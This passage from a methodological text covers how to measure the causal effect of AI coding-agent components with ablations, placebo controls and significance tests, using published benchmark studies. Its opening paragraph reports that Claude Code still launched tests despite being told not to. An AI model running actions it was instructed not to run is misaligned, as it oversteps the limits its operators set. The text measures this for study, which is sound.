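Lin and colleagues measured how well the agents obeyed the instruction not to run tests. Codex launched almost none. Claude Code still launched about 0.8 per task, compared with about 9 when it was allowed to test, and roughly half of the tests it launched despite the instruction gave a usable pass or fail. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the Verified tasks with the harness blocking Claude Code's test commands, and Claude Code solved 63 tasks.

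None of the six differences is significant. Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Only the comparison for Codex on the Verified tasks passed. For the other five, 100 tasks were too few to rule out a difference that large. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the restriction has little effect is well supported for one comparison and plausible for the rest.

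Another of their findings may explain why running tests made so little difference. In 81% to 100% of the tasks that Claude Code and Codex failed, the final patch had passed the agent's own checks, so those checks gave the agent no reason to change it.

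## Measuring an effect by experiment

Statisticians compare an agent with and without a component by defining two potential outcomes for each task. Y(1) is the outcome if the agent has the component, and Y(0) is the outcome if it doesn't. The component's effect on a task is Y(1) − Y(0), and its average effect is the mean of these differences over all the tasks. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the effect is 1 for a task the agent completes only with the component, −1 for a task it completes only without the component, and 0 for the rest.

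People who test agents can compare how the same task turns out with and without a component. After a run with the component, they can restore the files to their original state, remove the component and give the agent the task again, as often as their budget allows. Medical researchers see only one of the two outcomes for each patient, because someone who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it.

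A model's outputs vary, so Y(1) and Y(0) are not fixed for a given task. For example, an agent might fix a bug in 7 of 10 runs with a reviewer and 5 of 10 without one. The two potential outcomes are then more useful as probabilities of success, estimated from repeated runs as about 0.7 and 0.5.

The comparison works only if every run starts afresh and half the runs really lack the component. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), an experiment on files of project instructions, the researchers removed the project's own copy in every condition, so the agent received only the text they supplied. Alternating runs with and without the component also helps, because if a vendor changes its model halfway through, the change affects both versions about equally.

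### From availability to use

The invented team's agent solved 69% of its tasks (138 of 200) with the reviewing step on and 65% (130 of 200) with it off, so the effect of availability is 4 percentage points. This figure is the right one for deciding whether to install the reviewer. But the agent called the reviewer on only half the tasks, so the average includes many runs in which it had little chance to help. The 4 points can be split by whether the agent calls the reviewer when it has one:

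4 = 0.5 × (effect when called) + 0.5 × (effect when not called).

If a reviewer that isn't called has no effect on the outcome, the second term is zero, and the effect of use is 4 / 0.5 = 8 points. This matches the 8 extra successes on the 100 reviewed tasks. The calculation uses only the two success rates and the call rate. It doesn't compare reviewed runs with unreviewed ones, so the agent's choice to send harder tasks for review doesn't bias the result.

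The same ratio is useful whenever people are offered a treatment and some don't take it. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin set out its assumptions in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996). For an agent, they amount to the following:

- The runs with and without the component are comparable, either because they cover the same tasks or because the experimenter assigned them at random.
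- One run doesn't affect another, as it might if they shared a memory store.
- Installing the component leads to some calls and never prevents one. This holds automatically if the agent can't call a component it doesn't have.
- The component changes the outcome only through being called.

The assumption that an uncalled component does nothing is the most doubtful, because a model usually sees a component's description whether or not it makes a call. If the reviewer's description made the agent more careful, and so added 2 points in the uncalled runs, the effect of use would be

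(4 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 6 points.

If the description distracted the agent and reduced performance by 2 points in those runs, the effect of use would be 10 points. A low call rate makes the estimate even more sensitive to error. With calls in only 5% of runs, a 1-point error in the effect of availability becomes a 20-point error in the effect of use.

The effect of use also applies only to the runs in which the agent chose to make a call, so it does not measure what forcing a call in the other runs would do.

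### Skills on 87 tasks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that built SkillAny, ran this kind of experiment on skill files in *SkillsBench*. *SkillsBench* tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with a set of human-written skills, for a total of 9,396 trials. Every trial began in a new container, an isolated copy of the working environment. The instructions did not mention the skills, so the agent had to find them through their names and descriptions.

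With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. These rates apparently include partial credit, since agents fully solved 31.3% of trials without skills and 47.7% with them. The gain in fully solved trials was about the same. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Li and colleagues also counted the trials in which the agent opened at least one of the task's own skills. GPT-5.5 did so in 99.2% of its trials in Codex, and Opus 4.7 in 68.2% of its trials in Claude Code. For Opus 4.7, the effect of availability is 61.2 − 43.0 = 18.2 points. If unopened skills do nothing, the effect of use is

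18.2 / 0.682 ≈ 26.7 points.

The last column below compares trials with an invocation to trials without one, the comparison warned against in the previous section. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and harness | Invocation rate | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Effect of availability | Effect of use | Invoked minus uninvoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
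| GPT-5.5, Codex | 99.2% | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 19.9 | Only 2 uninvoked trials |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 68.2% | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 26.7 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 54.0% | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 46.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 18.1 |

For Opus 4.7, the misleading comparison recovers only a third of the estimated effect. Its pass rate was 63.9% in the 178 trials where it opened a skill and about 55.4% in the other 83. If the unopened skills did nothing, those 83 trials would have had the same 55.4% without skills. The other 178 must then have had a rate of about 37.2% without skills, to give the overall 43.0%. So Opus 4.7 tended to open skills on jobs it would otherwise have done badly:

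8.5 = 26.7 − 18.2,

where 18.2 is now the difference between 55.4% and 37.2%. (It equals the effect of availability by coincidence.)

The misleading comparison happens to be about right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it gives twice the estimated effect for Flash Lite. The Flash Lite figures are uncertain. If we treat all the trials as independent, the 95% interval for its 4.1-point gain runs from about −2.5 to 10.7, and dividing by the invocation rate more than doubles the interval's width. Someone who had only the runs with skills couldn't tell whether the comparison was too low, too high or about right.

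The 16.6-point average comes from a favorable set of tasks. Each task came with skills that suited it, and Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Someone who installs a few skills for everyday work would probably gain less. Even among the selected tasks, 13 of the 87 had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or about 4 trials out of 54, so chance could explain some of the drops.

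Their rule for choosing which trials to count could also hide some of the harm a skill does. They preferred trials that ended in a normal pass or fail, and counted a timeout as a failure only if they had no replacement. If a skill makes the agent slower, replacing the trials that timed out removes part of the skill's effect from the results. Few of the counted trials timed out, but that figure leaves out the timeouts that were replaced.

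### Could unopened skills have an effect?

*SkillsBench* has no condition in which the agent sees only the descriptions, so it can't show whether they help by themselves, though they might. Among the features Li and colleagues found in the most helpful skills was a description specific enough for the agent to recognize at once as relevant. In the flood-risk task, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with a skill that specifies the standard statistical distribution for floods. If a description named the right method, a model that already knew the method might not need to read further.

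This uncertainty is tolerable for Opus 4.7. The effect of use would be 24.4 points instead of 26.7 if the unopened skills had raised its pass rate by 5 points in the uninvoked trials, and 29.0 if they had lowered it by 5 points. For Flash Lite, the same assumptions give a range of 3 to 15 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a call. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pools of skills in which one was the intended match for the task. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the intended skill's share of the skills agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success remained stable. Related skills could also provide useful guidance. Counting only the intended skill as a call would therefore make the divisor far too small and attribute the other skills' effects to it. Li and colleagues avoid most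 of this problem by counting any skill that came with the task.

*SkillsBench* also includes a separate condition in which three agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks. Their pass rates fell below the rates without any skills, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. In 10 of 12 trials that Li and colleagues examined from the Codex and Gemini CLI group, the agent never mentioned the skills. They list this as one reason for the poor results. But an agent that ignores its skills should do as well as one that has none, so this would not explain a drop of 11 points. Either those trials were not typical, which is possible because Li and colleagues picked cases with extreme differences, or the two conditions differed in some way besides the skills' contents.

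### Twelve gains and four losses

The invented team's 4-point effect rests on 12 gains and 4 losses. If the reviewing step made no difference, each of those 16 tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 12 or more gains would be

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2^16 = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.038.

The numbers in the first bracket are the ways of getting exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 gains. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.077. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The test leaves out the 184 tasks with the same grade both times because they carry no information about whether the step helps or harms.

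The result isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold. If one task had changed from a loss to a gain, making 13 gains and 3 losses, p would have been 0.021. A common approximation to the same test gives 0.046 for the original result, which is below 5% and a good reason not to take the threshold too seriously. The evidence favors the reviewer, but not strongly, and the p-value is not the probability that the reviewer is useless.

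Pairing the results by task makes the estimate much more precise. If the team had treated 138 of 200 and 130 of 200 as results from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been 4.7 points. With pairing it is about 2.0 points, because the comparison no longer includes the large differences in difficulty between tasks.

### How many repeats a 4-point effect needs

The team could reduce the remaining uncertainty by running everything again. The number of repeats depends on how much the score varies between identical runs. In the experiment described earlier, Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks. Their estimates of the number of runs agree with a standard formula:

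runs of each version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues list effects of 1, 2, 5 and 10 points. For 4 points, the formula gives

15.7 × (1.5 / 4)² ≈ 2.2,

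so three full runs of each version would be enough. With the highest standard deviation they observed, 1.8 points, it would take four.

The hypothetical team has only 200 tasks, and a score based on fewer tasks is noisier. If its tasks are about as unpredictable as those in the experiment, σ is 1.5 × √(500/200) ≈ 2.4 points, so the team needs six runs of each version, or 2,400 attempts in all.

An agent's scores can vary between runs even without deliberate randomness in the model. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model chooses among likely next tokens, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores between 19.8% and 25.2% in ten runs of one agent at temperature zero, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which token ranks first when the top candidates are close. In two of their runs on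 a Django task, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

The figure of 1.5 points also can't be applied to other experiments. Jarmak warns that the spread is "not a universal constant" and recommends measuring it locally. It varied by model in *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work on changing web applications. Over three runs, the grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 for the model Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The 0.001 gap between the grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is therefore too small to show that either model is better. According to the formula, detecting a difference of 0.04 in the grade requires one run of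 each version with a model as steady as Fable 5 and about ten with the noisier models, after a correction for the small number of runs. These numbers are rough because they are based on standard deviations from only three runs.

More repeats also don't make up for a small set of tasks. For N tasks with r runs of each version per task, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

(s² + 2v / r) / N,

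where v is the average variance of a single run's outcome on one task, and s² measures how much the true effect differs between tasks. Repeats shrink only the part with v. In *SkillsBench*, the change in pass rate ranged from −7.4 points on one task to +92.6 on another, so s² is large. Running the same 87 tasks ten more times would say little about the effect of skills on an 88th.

### One run per version, and twenty corrected tests

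In *AI Harness Engineering*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) propose testing a harness at four levels. The lowest level gives the agent only the task and the project's files. The second adds lists of tools and test commands, the third adds notes about the project, and the highest adds instructions for reproducing the bug and verifying the fix. They tried each level once on one small task, in which a login program has to reject an empty password.

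All four runs produced a working patch, so the experiment found no effect on whether the agent fixed the bug, but it was too small to detect one. The full set of tests finished at the lowest level and timed out at the other three. With only one run per level, it's impossible to tell whether the richer harness contributed to the timeouts. Zhong and Zhu say the task illustrates their method and isn't meant to support comparisons of performance.

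They do conclude that the quality of the evidence rises with the level, since only the highest level produced a record of the original bug and a report linking each requirement to a check. This is true but unsurprising, because only the highest level instructed the agent to write them. However, they label the outcome at the lowest level a "verified success" and the outcomes at the two middle levels "unverified", although their own rule requires a verification procedure that the lowest level doesn't have.

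*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more careful comparison. The Asclepius agent runs a simulated emergency department. It adds three components to a baseline agent: an operating manual that another agent rewrites between shifts, a library of clinical skills, and three helper agents for choosing the next patient, forming a diagnosis and completing the treatment. Both versions worked through the same ten shifts of twelve patients each. A language model graded each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions (the urgent steps a patient needs), timeliness, and the decision about where to send the patient next.

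Yuan and colleagues compared four other systems with the baseline on five scores each, counting the overall score, which makes 20 tests. If none of the systems differed from the baseline and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

They therefore corrected the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the results by p-value and applies stricter thresholds to the smaller ones, so that on average no more than 5% of the reported findings should be false. After the correction, the full system's gain in critical actions, from 2.94 to 3.67, had a p-value below 0.001. Timeliness also improved, but diagnosis hardly changed.

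Yuan and colleagues also dealt with a bias that correcting p-values can't fix. The agent that rewrote the manual had seen the results of six of the ten shifts, and the researchers had picked the version of the manual that scored best on those six, so its scores there are probably too high. On the four shifts that played no part in the selection, the overall gain was 0.19 points, compared with 0.36 on the other six, and was no longer significant. The gain in critical actions remained significant at 0.63 points (p = 0.024), and they treat that as their main result.

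Even this experiment has only one run of each version per shift, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Its 120 patients provide less evidence than 120 independent cases would, because the twelve patients in a shift compete for the same beds and staff, and one bad decision early in a run can affect all of them. The statistical model allows for differences between patients and between shifts, but not for a run that happens to go well or badly as a whole, so its p-values may be too small.

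A cruder test treats each shift as a single result. Critical actions improved in all ten shifts. If the components made no difference, the chance of all ten changing in the same direction would be 2 / 2^10 ≈ 0.002. That is good evidence of a real gain, although six of the shifts were also used to select the manual. The other four alone give 2 / 2^4 = 0.125, the lowest value possible with four shifts. Four more language models graded the same runs with similar results, so the gain probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the first grader. Regrading the same runs doesn't rule out chance variation in the runs themselves.

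The ranking of the components is much less certain than the gain from the whole system. When Yuan and colleagues added one component at a time to the baseline, the rewritten manual brought the largest overall improvement and the helper agents the smallest. But on the four unseen shifts, the helper agents scored highest, at 3.97, and the manual scored 3.82, barely above the baseline's 3.78.

### Instructions that agents followed without clear benefit

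More than 60,000 public software projects include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes the project and gives coding agents instructions for working on it. Vendors recommend including one. The harness puts the file into the model's input at the start of every run, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to open it. Making the file available therefore has the same effect as using it.

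Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested the files with four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with a smaller GPT-5.1 model, and Qwen Code with a Qwen3 model. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file generated by a language model. The agents also attempted each of the 138 new tasks once with the developers' file.

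| Comparison | Tasks | Average change in success rate (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file against no file | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Generated file against no file | New tasks | −2.0 | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against no file | New tasks | +2.4 | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against generated file | New tasks | +4.4 | 0.038 |

The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They used tools specific to the project 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code when a file was present. The traces alone would be strong evidence that the files were working as intended.

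These files often include an overview of the project to help the agent find the right code, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with the overview as without it, except the smaller GPT-5.1 model, which took significantly more with it. In that model's traces, Gloaguen and colleagues saw it searching for the instruction file and rereading it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its input.

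Generated files also raised the average cost of a run, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks (p < 0.00001 for both). Gloaguen and colleagues write that the developers' files raised costs by "at most 19%", but their own cost figures imply that 19% is the average over the four agents and that the increase for GPT-5.2 was about 42%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* mentions an earlier study of Codex agents, which reported that the files save time and tokens. The effect on cost may therefore depend on the agent, the tasks or the way the file reaches the model.

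Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files don't generally improve success. This is fair for generated files, whose average effect was slightly negative on both sets of tasks, but too strong for the developers' files. Those files produced an average gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −1.4 to +6.2 points. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a useless file from one well worth its cost. Running each task a second or third time would have narrowed the range.

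The finding that developers' files beat generated ones is also weaker than it looks. It is the only one of the four comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and under the correction that Yuan and colleagues used, the smallest of four p-values has to be below 0.0125. All the tasks were in Python, which is common in the models' training data. A file might help more with a language or a set of tools that is rare in that data, and it can also help in ways the tests don't measure, such as keeping the code consistent with a project's conventions.

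## Testing whether a component's content matters

Removing a component from an agent usually changes several things at once. Suppose a coding agent receives a page of notes from earlier jobs at the start of every run, and a team compares its success rate with and without the page. Removing the page takes away the information in it, but also shortens the model's input, removes a heading and a numbered list, makes each model call cheaper, and may change how many steps the agent takes. If the success rate falls by 5 points, the team can't tell whether the agent needed the information or would have done as well with any page of text in that place.

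A placebo control helps to separate these explanations. The team runs a third version in which the page keeps its heading, layout and length but contains nothing useful. The effect of the notes then has two parts:

notes − no notes = (notes − placebo) + (placebo − no notes).

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of everything the placebo preserves. If the agent succeeds in 65% of runs with the notes, 64% with the placebo and 60% with neither, only 1 point of the 5-percentage-point gain comes from the notes' content. The same method can detect a content-blind module, because its output stays the same when it receives nonsense.

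### Altering an agent's past experience

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that keep records of past tasks and receive some of those records when a new task begins. The model never changes, so any improvement must come through the records. A raw record lists the actions and results of an earlier successful run. A condensed record is short advice that a model wrote from earlier runs, such as "look up the exact name if the search results are ambiguous".

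The study covers four agent systems, 13 models and nine benchmarks, though each system ran with only some of the models and benchmarks. ExpeL collects its records in advance, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory add records as they work. ReasoningBank supplies only condensed records, and the other three supply both kinds. The models range from a small Qwen3 model to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmarks include factual questions, mathematics, simulated websites and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

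| Alteration | Records altered | What the agent still receives | What a change in success could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Both kinds | Nothing | Information, heading or length |
| Emptying | Both kinds | The heading | Information or length |
| Shuffling | Raw | The same steps in random order | The order of the steps |
| Irrelevant content | Both kinds | Text in a similar format | Relevance to the task |
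| Corruption | Condensed | Advice with some words replaced | The missing words |
| Symbols | Condensed | Heading, numbering and punctuation marks | Meaning or length |

Altering raw records often greatly reduced task success. G-Memory with the largest Qwen3 model completed 78.4% of 134 ALFWorld tasks. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its curated examples of past runs with irrelevant ones, it completed 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks. When they replaced its condensed advice with symbols, it completed 77.6%, or one fewer. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in records of the agents' own runs reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

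Condensed records mattered much less in most comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ExpeL answered 53 of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and between 47 and 56 when the condensed records were altered. Larger Qwen3 models did better overall than smaller ones but were no more sensitive to changes in the condensed records.

In the ReasoningBank tests, no raw records were present to overshadow the advice. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the condensed records lowered success in all four areas of WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites. Replacing them with corrupted advice, irrelevant advice or symbols made little difference, and sometimes raised success slightly. In the formula above, the first bracket is close to zero and the second is positive. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from the presence of a block of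 text or from its style.

Chance could also explain this, since success would fall in all four areas about one time in 16 even if the records had no effect. The evidence that the records' content adds little is stronger than the evidence that their mere presence helps.

On some factual questions, neither kind of record seemed to matter. Qwen3-32B in ExpeL answered 62 of 100 questions from one benchmark with intact records and 63 to 65 with each of the seven alterations that left something in place. Zhao and colleagues think the model already knew enough to answer. On another benchmark, Musique, replacing the advice with symbols lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 48 to 45 but raised Qwen3-14B's from 37 to 44. With only 100 questions, differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance.

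### Flaws in the altered records

Several of these alterations are imperfect placebos. In the published example of condensed advice, the symbol version replaces two long sentences with a few short groups of punctuation marks, so the length changes along with the meaning. The corrupted version replaces some words with codes such as "CORRUPTED_842", but the advice to look up exact names and refine the search is still readable, so an agent that relied on it might do just as well with that version.

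Replacing the original record with an irrelevant raw record could, by contrast, overstate how much the original helped. In the published example, a question about a person's place of birth is paired with searches for two mathematicians and the final answer "yes". An agent that imitated this could do worse than one given no example, and the comparison would count that extra loss as a benefit of the original record.

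The difference between raw and condensed records is probably still real in these systems. Removing records doesn't add anything misleading, and with GPT-4o, removing raw records substantially hurt performance on most benchmarks, while removing condensed records usually had little effect. But raw records can also show the model how to format its actions, so their advantage may not come only from lessons about the task.

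### Reading a record without scoring differently

An unchanged score doesn't show that an agent ignored its records. The model's training may already have covered the advice. The agent may have read the symbols, identified them as useless and continued without them. It may also have taken different actions that received the same score. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use in terms of behavior, but their main comparisons measure success, which misses many changes in behavior.

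Gains on some tasks can also cancel out losses on others. Zhao and colleagues classified cases in which the agent succeeded without condensed advice but failed with it. Their percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply at least 31 such cases among WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. The agent still succeeded on more of the 187 tasks with the advice than without it, so gains outnumbered losses and the outcome changed on more than 60 tasks. Some outcomes would have changed on a simple rerun, but the total is large enough that the advice could have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

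In one failed run, the agent had to find the refund for a canceled order. It cited a stored tip against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, and answered from the list of orders. In the run without advice, it opened the details and answered correctly. The agent's stated reason and a single pair of runs don't prove that the tip changed the outcome, but they suggest that the agent doesn't ignore the advice it reads.

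Zhao and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the output of several Qwen3 models was to each part of the input. Condensed records scored low throughout, and the history of the agent's actions scored highest. But Zhao and colleagues calculated this only at the agent's final step. If advice had shaped the first few actions, much of its influence would by then appear in the action history.

A more direct way to test whether an agent uses a note is to change one harmless detail in it and observe the agent's next action. Suppose one version of the note lists folder A as the location of the test files, another lists folder B, and both folders contain a copy. If the agent opens the listed folder in 18 of 20 runs with each version, it is clearly using the note. If it also completes the task in all 40 runs, the choice of folder made no difference to the outcome.

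### Instructions and neutral text of equal length

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, controlled the length of the text much more tightly. (A different team tested pools of skills in *Demystifying Agent Skills*.) Most of their report is about making harnesses cheaper, but one experiment tests instructions for ALFWorld. The instructions have a paragraph of advice for one of six families of tasks, such as heating an object, and a paragraph of general guidance.

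They tested all four combinations of the two paragraphs (a two-by-two design) and added two controls. One control kept the general guidance but swapped in the advice for a different family. The other replaced the instructions with symbols unrelated to the task, and software checked before every call that the full input had the same number of tokens as with the real instructions. The model Qwen3.5-9B attempted 2,133 tasks three times in each of the six conditions.

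| Instructions | Average success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Family advice and general guidance | 65.7% | 31,400 |
| Family advice only | 62.0% | 28,700 |
| General guidance only | 49.2% | 38,900 |
| None | 41.7% | 34,100 |
| Another family's advice and general guidance | 48.3% | 43,300 |
| Neutral symbols of equal length | 41.4% | 43,300 |

The full instructions raised success by 24 points compared with no instructions, while the neutral text lowered it by 0.3. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the content. In the three rounds, success was 23.4 to 25.1 points higher with the full instructions than with the neutral text, and no 95% interval went below 18.8.

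The version with swapped advice also contains the general guidance, so the right comparison is with general guidance alone, which scored 0.9 points higher. The swapped version's 6.6-point gain over no instructions is therefore not evidence that the swapped advice helped. Household advice, however fluent, helped only when it suited the task.

The neutral text also explains the cost. The full instructions reduced use by only 2,700 tokens per task, but this small saving combines two much larger effects. In thousands of tokens,

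31.4 − 34.1 = (31.4 − 43.3) + (43.3 − 34.1) = −11.9 + 9.2 = −2.7.

Text of that length added about 9,200 tokens per task, because the model reread it at every call. The content saved about 11,900 tokens, mainly because the agent needed 26 or 27 calls per task instead of 36. An ablation alone would have shown only the net saving of about 2,700 tokens.

This is strong evidence for these instructions with this model in this simulation. But the three rounds repeated the same tasks, and some of the simulated homes had appeared in the training set. A string of symbols also doesn't read like an instruction. The swapped advice partly addresses this problem because it is ordinary prose about similar tasks.

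Jiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a small test with images. A model answered 62.5% of 40 questions correctly with the basic prompt and 65.0% with instructions for grounding its answers in the picture. It also scored 65.0% with generic instructions of equal length, and it got the same questions right with either set. Without this comparison, the 2.5-point gain might have looked like a benefit of grounding. But 2.5 points is one question in 40, so even the gain from adding text is doubtful.

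A control can also have the model produce a component's content without letting the system use it. HarnessMinusMinus has the model write several actions in advance, with conditions for running them, so that the harness can execute them without another model call. In one version, the model still wrote the actions but the harness never executed them. That version solved 245 of 257 programming tasks, while the full system solved 241 and used 18.6% fewer tokens. Both differences could be due to chance. But because both versions asked the model to plan ahead, the comparison separates the effect of executing the planned actions from any benefit of planning them.

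### Repairing a rule and then corrupting it

A drop in performance after damaging a component's content is ambiguous evidence, because almost any system gets worse with bad enough input. An improvement after repairing the content is also ambiguous if the new version changes other things. Doing both is more convincing, particularly if the same errors disappear with the repair and return with the damage.

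*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) did this in a simulated mining settlement. Saboteurs cut a mine's supports at night, part of the mine collapses days later, and a fixed procedure called the tribunal decides the cause. The tribunal examines the site closely for tool marks only if the warning before the collapse was sudden. The rule under test requires each warning to keep the reading it replaced. Without that earlier reading, a sudden warning looks like an old one, and the tribunal may skip the close examination and blame an innocent inhabitant.

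| Version | Verdicts on real sabotage | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 107 | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| After the repair | 107 | 75 | 28 | 4 |
| Earlier readings intact | 102 | 70 | 28 | 4 |
| Earlier readings all deleted | 102 | 35 | 28 | 39 |

The repair added the earlier readings and the code that uses them. The corruption experiment deleted only the readings and left that code in place, so the errors depended on the information in the readings and not just on the extra code. The number of unexplained cases stayed at 28, so the repaired tribunal did not avoid errors by reaching fewer verdicts.

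The 102 verdicts come from ten of the eleven simulated histories used for the repair, so the experiments are not independent confirmations. Five of those ten histories account for the whole improvement, and none of the ten got worse. Marsden and colleagues also varied the probability of deleting the readings. Errors stayed at 4 when the chance of deletion was 25% and jumped to 39 when it was 50%. They attribute the point at which errors jumped to their use of the same random draws in every history, so the result doesn't show that a system can safely lose a quarter of its records.

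Another of their experiments shows that a component can help or harm depending on its content. When they hid the inhabitants' beliefs from the tribunal, correct verdicts rose from 70 to 75 and false accusations fell from 4 to 0. No belief in those histories came from a witness to the sabotage. When they later gave one inhabitant a true eyewitness account, the tribunal named the saboteur in 16 of 107 verdicts and named no one else. A team that had tested the belief store only on histories without witnesses would have had good reason to remove it.

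The inhabitants and the tribunal in these experiments are deterministic programs, not language models, and the people who built the settlement also tested it. A language model might notice a missing reading and look for the information elsewhere, or overlook the reading when it is present. The experiments are a good example of how to design such a test, but they provide little evidence of how often corrupted records harm real agents.

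### From stored memory to benefit

Testing memory involves all these questions, because a record has to pass through several steps before it can improve a result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) names four: preservation, access, utilization and effect. Access is easier to check if we divide it into retrieving the record and placing it in the model's input.

| Step | How it can fail | How to check |
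|---|---|---|
| Stored | A summary leaves out the important detail | Read the memory store |
| Retrieved | The record ranks fourth and the harness takes three | Read the list of retrieved records |
| Placed in the input | The harness cuts the text to save space | Read the stored input |
| Used | The model acts the same whatever the record contains | Change a detail and compare actions |
| Helpful | The model follows outdated advice and fails | Compare outcomes with a placebo and with no record |

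A stored record can stop reaching the model even if no one deletes it. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, ReasoningBank retrieves the three stored items most similar to the new task. As the store grows, an old item can drop out of the top three and never be retrieved again, although anyone who inspects the store will still find it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

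The survey recommends comparing an agent that keeps its memory with a matched agent whose memory has been reset. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the memory as a whole is worth having. But if it shows no benefit, the failure could be at any of the five steps. For example, the agent might have stored the wrong things, never retrieved the right ones, or followed them without doing any better.

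A placebo test can understate the value of records' content if the records rarely reach the model. A record that adds 10 points whenever it is in the input adds only 2 points on average if the harness retrieves it in 20% of runs. The reviewing step's 8-point effect of use fell to 4 points over all tasks for the same reason. A team could easily miss a 2-point difference and conclude that the content is worthless, when the problem is the search that retrieves it.

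## Components that depend on each other, and the cause of a single result

Suppose a coding agent has two checkers that both catch the same error, a login form that accepts an empty password. A team removes checker A, and the success rate doesn't change because checker B still catches the error. The team restores A, removes B, and again sees no change. If the team concludes that neither checker does anything and removes both, the error gets through every time.

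Both ablations were accurate. Each one measured the effect of a checker while the other was running, and that effect was zero.

### Measuring the dependence

To measure how two components depend on each other, a team needs the outcome in four versions of the system. Write Y11 for the outcome with both components, Y10 with only A, Y01 with only B, and Y00 with neither. The interaction is

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

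This is the effect of A when B is present, Y11 − Y01, minus the effect of A when B is absent, Y10 − Y00.

| Case | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers that catch the same error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A search tool that returns file numbers, and a reader that opens files by number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Two unrelated parts that each add 20 points | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

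The interaction also explains why the results of single removals don't add up to the total gain. The loss from removing A is Y11 − Y01, the loss from removing B is Y11 − Y10, and the total gain from having both is Y11 − Y00. So

(loss from removing A) + (loss from removing B) − (total gain) = interaction.

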